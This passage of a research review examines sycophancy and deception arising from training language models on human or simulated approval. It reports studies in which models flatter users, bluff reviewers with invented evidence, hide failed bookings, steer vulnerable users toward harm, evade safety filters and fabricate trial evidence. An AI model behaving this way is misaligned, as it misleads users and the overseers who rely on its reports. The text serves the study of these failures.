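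The +23.4% for Chatbot Arena is harder to dismiss. In that dataset, people vote on answers to their own prompts, where bias should be greatest if the conjecture about separate raters is right. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and raters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The researchers also didn't train any models on these choices, though by the amplification formula, even a small gap can have a large effect if training optimizes strongly enough.

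Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as a reason to base feedback on explicit rules or AI judges, which might avoid human biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can have the same problem. They asked a language model to write grading instructions for desirable values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

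They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that emphasized one of 20 such values or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the judge emphasized the value, and in 36.9% when it emphasized the opposite. The gap had grown from 0.3 points after 10 steps, but 3 points is still small, given that the researchers had picked values likely to favor sycophancy. Among 20 values chosen at random, some gaps were reversed.

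### Whether people like advice that serves them worse

Choices in a dataset show which answers people prefer, but not how those answers affect them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both. It first compared 11 chatbots with human advisers on personal questions, and found that the chatbots affirmed what users had done or planned to do about 49% more often. On posts from a Reddit forum where other members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time.

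In two experiments, a total of 1,605 people imagined being in one of four conflicts from that forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The table shows the effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | First imagined-conflict experiment | Second imagined-conflict experiment | Live chat |
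|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophantic advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated it 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted its source more. Training a chatbot on these ratings would reward it for giving such advice.

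In the imagined conflicts, this can reasonably be called a disservice, because forum members had agreed that the person was at fault. In the live chats, nobody established who was right, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Cheng and colleagues also note that they had no neutral condition. The ratings therefore compare approval with disapproval, and part of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism.

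In the second experiment, half of the participants were told that the reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI rated the adviser as less trustworthy and the advice as worse, but sycophancy changed their judgment of the conflict about as much as it changed the other group's.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI used a similar user preference to train an update to ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On April 24 and 25, the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

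By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers, which had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

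Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, so they can reflect any bias people have toward answers that agree with them. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's review before the launch failed for a related reason. The model did well on standard evaluations and in a small user trial, which relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people like flattery, such a trial will favor a flattering model just as the reward did, so it provides little independent evidence. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went with the users' positive reaction. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over such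 problems even when user trials look good.

OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The profiles were synthetic, and the researchers wrote each question to tempt the model into agreeing with the person in the profile, so real memories may have a smaller effect.

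### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Chatbots still often give in when a user keeps pressing. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in September 2026 on 390 scenarios in which a simulated user pushes for a favored conclusion over five messages. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated test data. An AI judge counted a conversation as a failure if the model gave in, praised too much or otherwise went beyond the evidence.

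Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. About a third of the failures were severe. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position when the user insisted without new evidence. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would miss most of them.

Pulipaka and colleagues used another 110 scenarios to score separately whether models were cold, meaning that they ignored or distorted what users had said about their feelings and circumstances. They compared the models' default behavior with how the models behaved under two sets of instructions.

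| Model | Instructions | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Default | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Default | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy with warmth | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

A single instruction can remove most of the sycophancy, so these models can evidently hold a position, though they don't by default. The third set of instructions was tuned on the study's own scoring rules, so its results may not carry over to other conversations.

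The failure rates also don't estimate how often chatbots flatter people in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues produced two versions of each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one, kept that one. This model is also among the eight they tested, so the selection may have raised its failure rate in particular. Older tests give very different figures. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) covers 17 mostly older models, which reversed their stance on anywhere from 5.3% of topics (Gemini 3 Flash) to 55.7% (the small open model Mistral-7B).

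More capable models reversed themselves less in that study, whereas several earlier studies had found more sycophancy in larger models. The study measured capability by overall LMArena score, which is based on users' votes between answers, so the models users liked best were among the least sycophantic. Voters presumably also reward accuracy and skill, which can outweigh their preference for agreement.

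Even within one study, a single rate can hide differences. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) had 11 models judge 240 short moral scenarios and then answer again after a remark from the user. A control condition left out the remark and kept everything else the same. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model reversed its verdict with the remark than without it.

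| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

A model's rank under one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to its rank under the other. A developer who tests only with "Are you sure?" could conclude that GPT-5 mini hardly gives way.

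Huang and Zhang also found that when the user stated an opposing opinion, reversals rose by about 40 points more on questions where the model's own answers were divided than on those where it always gave the same verdict. The amplification formula similarly predicts that training changes little where the base model almost never agrees with the user. Real users probably ask for advice most often about cases that are not clear-cut.

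Models are sometimes right to change an answer under pressure. On arithmetic problems, one model recalculated and corrected its own mistakes, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

### Imitation of raters' taste, or manipulation

A chatbot that agrees with the user's misconception about muscle and fat may have learned it from raters who share it. It would then give everyone the same answer, including users who guess correctly, so it would be mistaken but not sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot would change its answer to match each user's guess. Huang and Zhang's control condition can distinguish these cases because it shows what the model answers without the user's remark.

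A model can learn to agree with users without planning to influence anyone. In the derivation by Shapira and colleagues, training only makes some of the base model's existing responses more frequent. A model trained on human writing has presumably seen a lot of flattery, and raters who enjoy it are enough to make the model flatter regularly instead of occasionally. Wang and colleagues accordingly group sycophancy with excessive length and politeness, as surface features that a reward happens to favor. They distinguish it from cases in which a model treats the evaluator itself as something to manipulate.

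A model would show evidence of strategy if, for example, it flattered people when it expected them to rate the answer and stopped when it expected no rating. The sycophancy experiments described here varied what the user said, what the model knew about the user and how the judge graded, but not whether the model expected a rating.

Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and flattery affected people more if they thought the adviser was objective. They mistook a reply that echoed their own view for an independent opinion. If that mistake leads someone not to make an apology they would have made after hearing the other side, the advice is manipulative by Tarsney's standard, which looks at the choices people would endorse with full information and time to think. But if someone knowingly asks for a pep talk before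 a job interview, the encouragement is neither manipulative nor sycophantic, unless it includes unfounded claims about their chances.

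## Whether training on human approval makes models better at misleading evaluators

Sycophancy requires a user who has revealed a view, but a model could also raise its ratings by making wrong answers look right to people who have no view yet. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with paid evaluators and concluded that ordinary RLHF makes models more convincing without making them better at the task. It is the best-known direct test of the idea, but a later reanalysis found serious faults in how the team trained its models.

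### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The first is correctness, which usually takes experts with unlimited time to establish. The second is the verdict of one person with limited time. The third is the training signal, an automatic score from a reward model that imitates such verdicts. The model being trained optimizes only the third, so it could learn tricks that raise this score but that any person would notice. The researchers expected it to learn tricks that also mislead people, because a reward model has the same weaknesses as the people it imitates.

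They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and answers a question about it. It chooses between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argues for its choice. In the second, a model writes a Python program. Each problem has 34 tests on average, and the program counts as correct if it passes all of them.

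The researchers trained two small, 7-billion-parameter models in three setups. For the reading questions, they used either a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, or a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The two-test score had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

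In the main study, 35 people with experience in reading and question answering had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them. They were paid more for correct verdicts.

### Telling approval apart from correctness

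In this invented example, greater accuracy and more convincing mistakes raise approval by almost the same amount:

| Model | Outputs that are right | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Approval | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| After, more accurate | 70% | 80% | 40% | 68% | 26% |
| After, more convincing when wrong | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% | 40% |

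The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept. It rises only in the last row, where the evaluators' error rate also rises.

The false positive rate can rise even if the model has learned no new way to persuade anyone, because training may remove its obvious mistakes and leave ones that are harder to spot on average. Wen and colleagues therefore calculated the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reading questions have only two possible answers, so the model must have chosen the same wrong answer both times, and only its arguments differ. The comparison is looser for programs, because two wrong programs can fail different numbers of tests.

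| Task and training reward | Change in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. If we treat it as constant, we can also use the table to work out which outputs gained approval. Every newly accepted output raises approval, but it raises the error rate if it is wrong and lowers it if it is right. The average of the increases in approval and error rate is therefore the increase in accepted wrong outputs. For programs, this is about 14 per 100 outputs, which accounts for practically all of the added approval. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted about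 11 more wrong answers per 100 outputs and about 5 fewer right ones.

Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three setups, so a few careless evaluators can't explain these results. People also tried at least as hard on the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds instead of 540) and testing them a little more.

As a control, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

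The starting model already invented evidence, but often so badly that evaluators noticed. After training, its inventions were more convincing. One answer about open-access publishing cited made-up statistics on its economic benefits, and the evaluator accepted the answer because of them. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than before, so evaluators had to rely on those tests instead of reading the code.

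### The faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on this work. When they reran the code for the reading questions, they noticed that the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, always A or always B. Even the starting model that the original team had published chose B in 88.5% of cases. This led them to inspect the code, where they found three faults:

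- The model saw only the beginning of each passage. The code cut passages of thousands of tokens to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer.
- The reward model didn't see the passage at all. It scored an argument from the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so it had no way to check a quotation or a fact.
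- In the programming task, the code cut off the problem description in 30 to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read.

The first two faults removed most of the incentive for accuracy. The model usually couldn't determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so training could reward little besides a convincing argument for a guess. In practice, developers would treat both faults as major bugs, because they want the model to learn the task.

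Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper mentions neither fault. This is slightly too harsh, since a table in the original paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But nothing in the table indicates that the model had to answer from a fragment.

They then repaired the setup with the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance level. They found no reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls.

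Since they had changed several things at once, they did another run with the new model and instructions but with the passages cut or missing again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passages mattered for learning the task. But by their definition, there was no reward hacking in this run either. This contradicts their summary, where they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text. Changing the model or the instructions was apparently enough to remove it.

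Their definition is also stricter than the original hypothesis, which requires only that the training reward rises without correctness rising to match. A model whose accuracy stays near 50% while its reward rises would fit that hypothesis well. In the original training, accuracy fell by only about two points, so whether accuracy falls is a poor test of whether a model has learned to mislead.

More importantly, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with people. They argue that a model must exploit its reward model before it can exploit human evaluators, so a repaired model that simply gets better at the task gives little cause for concern. That is reasonable, but a model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong. They also didn't rerun the other two setups. Each run took eight high-end GPUs about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

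They agree that, in theory, optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. They also find the risk plausible for future models. But they question whether standard training on feedback from annotators, who are hired to judge answers, has the large effects that the original study reported.

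### The reply, and what survives

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately made the reward models flawed to imitate flawed human supervision. They argued that real judges can't check a long article in a few minutes either, and that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and at companies with less computing power than the leading labs. They had not instructed the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or rewarded deception itself. They maintained that the misleading behavior was unintended, but accepted that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

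This is partly convincing. A 5,000-token passage has nearly 4,000 words, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so a rushed rater does judge many arguments by how they sound. But the rater can still look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not. The original team had cited earlier experiments in which judges also lacked the full text, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as debates between two models and a tool that verified quotations.

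The reply is less convincing about why the model was given shortened passages. Raters' lack of time doesn't justify withholding text from the model that has to answer. In the theory of partly informed judges, the agent knows what happened and the judge does not. Here the model usually didn't know either. It learned to bluff, which is a different problem from hiding something it knows, and access to the full passage might have prevented it.

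The reply also describes the study differently than the paper did. In the paper, Wen and colleagues criticized others for using "brittle rewards designed to be hacked" and presented their own setup as standard practice. Deliberately flawed reward models are a legitimate way to study what flawed supervision can cause, but they can't show how often standard training has the same effects.

Nobody has challenged the finding that evaluators with the passage in front of them accepted many more of the model's wrong answers after this training. The study therefore still shows that a model can learn arguments that mislead people by optimizing a score that can't detect mistakes, even though no person takes part in that training.

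The programming result is better supported than the reading results. Most problem descriptions were complete, the tests gave the model some information about correctness, and Chandna and colleagues would themselves be surprised if the cut-off text explained most of the effect. But the reward was a hand-made rule based only on two easy tests, and only ten people judged the programs. The increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049). The result is good evidence about training on a couple of visible tests, which should matter to developers of coding agents, but weaker evidence about reward models trained on human preferences.

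### How well people notice that an assistant is wrong

Even if training made a model's mistakes more convincing, raters might learn to distrust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The questions were hard, and people got only about half of them right.

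In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

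| Participants' initial view on the fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Switched, advisor always right before | Switched, right half the time | Switched, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (106 people) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct (97 people) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

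People who learned the correct answers trusted a bad advisor less, but 61% of the unsure participants still followed an advisor that had just been wrong four times in a row. Without that feedback, the advisor's record made no significant difference. In the last row, the advisor argued against a correct answer that people had been about 95% sure of, and almost half of those with the bad advisor abandoned that answer.

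Across the researchers' pooled experiments, the model was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but this advantage depended on how confident people were beforehand. It was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident in their first answer, and only about 1 point for those who were 50% confident. Even people who resisted a false argument seldom concluded that the advisor was unreliable. In the third experiment, participants who received no feedback accepted false answers less often than true ones during the first four conversations (48% against 81%), yet they trusted the bad advisor no less in the fifth.

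The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and everyone learned the correct answers. GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of conversations, and the human advisors did so in 65%. A good record also helped GPT-5 much more than it helped the human advisors. In the last conversation with GPT-5, 90% of people switched after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisors.

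This matters for RLHF because raters seldom find out which of their verdicts were wrong. If a model became more misleading during training, raters would probably keep trusting and rewarding it. Hiring experts may help less than expected, since people who claimed more expertise in a subject were no better than others at resisting false advice.

But the advisors in the study by Jones and colleagues misled people because of an instruction, so the experiments don't show whether RLHF produces such behavior. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and most were students at one American university. Paid raters might be more careful, although the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had money at stake and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers to reading questions.

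### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive test would combine the repaired training with the human evaluation that the reanalysis left out. For the reading questions, it would need three versions of one model: the starting model, a version trained on ratings from people who had three minutes and the full passage, and a version trained on the known answers. The model and the reward model should both be given complete passages. Before recruiting evaluators, the researchers should check that the reward model does better than chance on new questions and that the starting model doesn't pick one answer letter too often. They should also repeat each kind of training several times, since a single run could be a fluke.

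Evaluators who didn't supply the training ratings would then judge right and wrong answers from all three versions, without knowing which version wrote each answer. They should receive no feedback, because raters usually don't. A second group could receive feedback to test whether it helps. The researchers could also ask each model, in a separate conversation, which answer it considers correct. If a model argues for an answer it rejects there, it is concealing what it considers correct, which is worse than guessing.

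The original study had only about 100 questions per setup that both versions got wrong. With one verdict on each answer, a sample that small will usually miss a change in the false positive rate of less than about 20 points. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% with 80% probability would require about 390 wrong answers from each version. With an equal number of right answers for comparison, evaluating three versions at three minutes per verdict would take about 117 hours, less than the 150 hours that Wen and colleagues needed for both tasks. Collecting new training ratings would take longer, about 430 hours at three minutes each for the 8,525 examples that their task-specific reward model used.

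If the original claim is right, the false positive rate should rise after training on hurried ratings, and rise more than it does after training on known answers. The model may simply have become a better writer, though, if acceptance of right answers rises just as much. If the reanalysis is right, accuracy should rise and wrong answers should be about as easy to spot as before.

Both could also be partly right. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the repaired training, while the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. Evaluators would then wrongly accept about 20 of every 100 answers, instead of 24, but they would catch only 30% of the model's mistakes, down from 53%.

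## What happens when models are trained on user ratings or on belief change

The model in Wen and colleagues' study had no information about the people who would judge its answers, so it could only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general. A chatbot trained on its own users' ratings can tailor its tricks to each person, because it has their messages and sometimes notes from earlier conversations. Companies still have good reasons to use these ratings, which cost nothing, arrive constantly and reflect what keeps customers coming back.

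In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what training on user feedback could lead to, the year before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. They used small models and simulated users, so their study is an early demonstration of what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

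The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round of training, the model talked with a batch of simulated users, and another language model predicted how each user would rate the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and those in the thumbs-down group less likely, and the updated model talked with the next batch.

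| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling, drugs or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and only the model sees the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the dangers, so that more users go ahead |
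| Politics | The user's question reveals their ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, although it already agreed too readily about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist considered taking medication from work and selling it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody would notice.

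The training method found such replies only through random variation in what the model wrote, so slightly more encouraging versions of ordinary answers must have been enough to start the shift toward them. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

### The booking assistant

In the booking setting, a simulated user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets, and the model calls a booking tool that returns an error. The user never sees the tool's output, and simulated users tended to give low ratings to replies that mentioned an error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it acted as if it had never called the tool, such as by asking for more details, and sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

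This is much like the hidden error message in the theory by Lang and colleagues, where hiding a failure earns more reward unless the judge is suspicious enough. A user who has just read that the tickets are booked has little reason to doubt it. They would eventually find out that the tickets weren't booked, but the reward was based only on a conversation with two replies.

The setup made hiding errors unusually easy to learn. The tool failed every time, and the model's instructions said that users can't see error messages and won't know about an error unless the model mentions it. The simulated rater's instructions said that the user doesn't like errors. But the model's instructions also prohibited giving any ticket details that didn't come from a successful call, so a model that invented a booking was breaking an explicit rule. The experiment shows that a reward can override such a rule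 when admitting a failure reliably lowers the score.

### Two susceptible users in a hundred

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behavior. That is plausible for bookings, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would value being told a hard truth. Later therapy experiments therefore mixed susceptible users, who rewarded the harmful behavior, with users who did not. For a user who overspends, the rater's instructions specified whether the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the spending or advise against it. The model saw notes describing the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

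Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. An invented example shows why such a small group is enough:

| Policy | Rating from susceptible users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourage everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
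| Encourage only susceptible users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

If the model couldn't tell the groups apart, it would score highest by discouraging everyone. If it can, it gains 5 points with each susceptible user and loses nothing with the others. A developer who watches the average rating sees it rise by 0.1.

In a follow-up, half of the users were susceptible, and the researchers varied the clues to which ones they were. Even without any notes, the model could identify susceptible users from hints in what they wrote. When the hints were subtle, it had difficulty after one message but could do so after two. When both groups opened with identical messages, it could only tell them apart by their later responses, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

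In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first, so it finds the harmful replies more slowly. The color result also means that a model can target susceptible users without understanding vulnerability, because any clue that predicts ratings is enough.

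A model that had only learned its raters' average taste would have answered both groups the same way. It's harder to tell whether the targeting was also deliberate. The researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done during training. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often described intending to persuade or mislead them for their own benefit. In one extreme test, where according to the notes thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent.

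### Why the standard tests missed it

The researchers evaluated their trained models on two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a standard test for toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference.

These tests measure other behaviors. One sycophancy test asks quiz questions and includes the user's own guess, and the other asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. None of them includes a failed booking or a person looking for permission to relapse. They also lack the clues that trigger the targeted behavior, so they can miss it.

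But the learned behavior also appeared outside its training setting. The model trained to give advice on risky actions consistently lied about bookings too, though it had never been trained on them. The tests missed this because they covered the wrong situations.

A language model judge recognized the harm in therapy and political conversations but often missed subtle nudging in the other two settings. This check also requires conversations like those used in training, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

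### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was to mix examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations. But they improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the fix had worked.

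The second repair was to have GPT-4o-mini filter the conversations before each round, removing any it classified as harmful. Other versions gave it a list of principles, had it grade harm on a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, or used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every case.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming success after a booking failed. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let many of these replies through, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. Training shifted the model toward behavior the filter missed, as with a sycophancy penalty that misses implied agreement.

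In therapy talk and politics, the model became harmful even though the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations. It had learned from borderline replies that passed the filter, then produced replies more harmful than any of them. Filtering training examples therefore doesn't set a limit on what the model will do after training.

### Rewarding the change in belief itself

A user's rating reflects many things besides what the model made them believe. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded the change in belief directly instead of using ratings. Developers might do something similar when they train models to sell or negotiate.

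Honest and dishonest persuasion are usually hard to tell apart, because a speaker can bring in any fact and somebody has to check it. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by using records of 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence. The model being trained plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list. A larger language model plays the juror and sees only the charge and what the prosecutor presents. If the prosecutor mentions a witness, document or date that isn't on the list, it is made up.

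The prosecutor presents three arguments, and after each one the juror states a probability of guilt. The reward is

reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score only rewards the right layout. No part of the reward depends on whether the prosecutor's claims are true, although the instructions call for honesty.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100. A neutral juror began with a 50% belief in guilt. A skeptical juror began at 10% and had instructions to demand overwhelming, corroborated proof.

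The smaller model's average effect on the skeptical juror's belief rose from a shift of 0.49 before training to 0.86 after 100 steps. The juror started with a belief of 0.1, so the average final belief rose from about 0.59 to about 0.96. The larger model's shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. Over the same training, invented claims increased from about one per game to more than six.

In one example, a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the real evidence included a constable's testimony that he had found the missing clothes under a bed. After the first argument, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted that there was no confession and no eyewitness to the theft. The trained prosecutor then made up a handwritten confession by one of the defendants. It also cited surveillance video from a pub, which could not have existed because the court's records end in 1913.

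The prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the skeptical one. The skeptical juror distrusted weak evidence, but it still believed the prosecutor because its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. When nobody checks a speaker's claims, demanding stronger evidence gives the speaker more to gain by inventing it.

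Wei and colleagues counted the invented claims using an automatic auditor that compared each argument with the evidence list. The auditor was the same language model that played the juror. It could identify false claims when it had the list, so as a juror it lacked information more than ability. Human reviewers checked the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, though they saw those verdicts before giving their own.

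The habit of inventing claims also spread to conversations the models hadn't trained on, in which a seller tries to interest a buyer in a house or a nutritionist advises a patient. The larger model's count of invented claims more than doubled in these conversations.

### What the reward favored

The auditor looked for 42 persuasion strategies. Wei and colleagues classify 31 as acceptable, such as logical argument and citing experts. They call the other 11 misaligned, including inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe.

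To find out which strategies the reward favored, the researchers analyzed 8,800 games against the skeptical juror. Some cases are easier to win and some versions of the prosecutor are more persuasive overall, so they subtracted the average effect of the case and of the prosecutor's model and instructions from the juror's final belief. If the juror ended at 0.8 where those averages predicted 0.7, the game counted as +0.1. They made the same adjustment to the record of which strategies each game contained, then correlated the adjusted strategies with the adjusted beliefs.

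Distorting evidence, dictating the juror's belief and inventing evidence were among the tactics most strongly correlated with larger belief shifts, and training had increased all three. Logical argument also correlated with larger shifts, as did anchoring, which means setting an early reference point for later judgments. A prosecutor could earn a high reward honestly, but the formula gave no extra reward for honesty, so training could settle on whatever was easiest to find. Inventing evidence has an obvious advantage because the list of true evidence is short and a model can always make up more.

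These are correlations in games where the prosecutor chose what to say, so they don't prove that each strategy caused the shift. Strategies also occur together, and the analysis can't fully separate their effects. For example, a prosecutor who invents a confession will probably also declare that guilt is now certain.

### Lying or failing to notice

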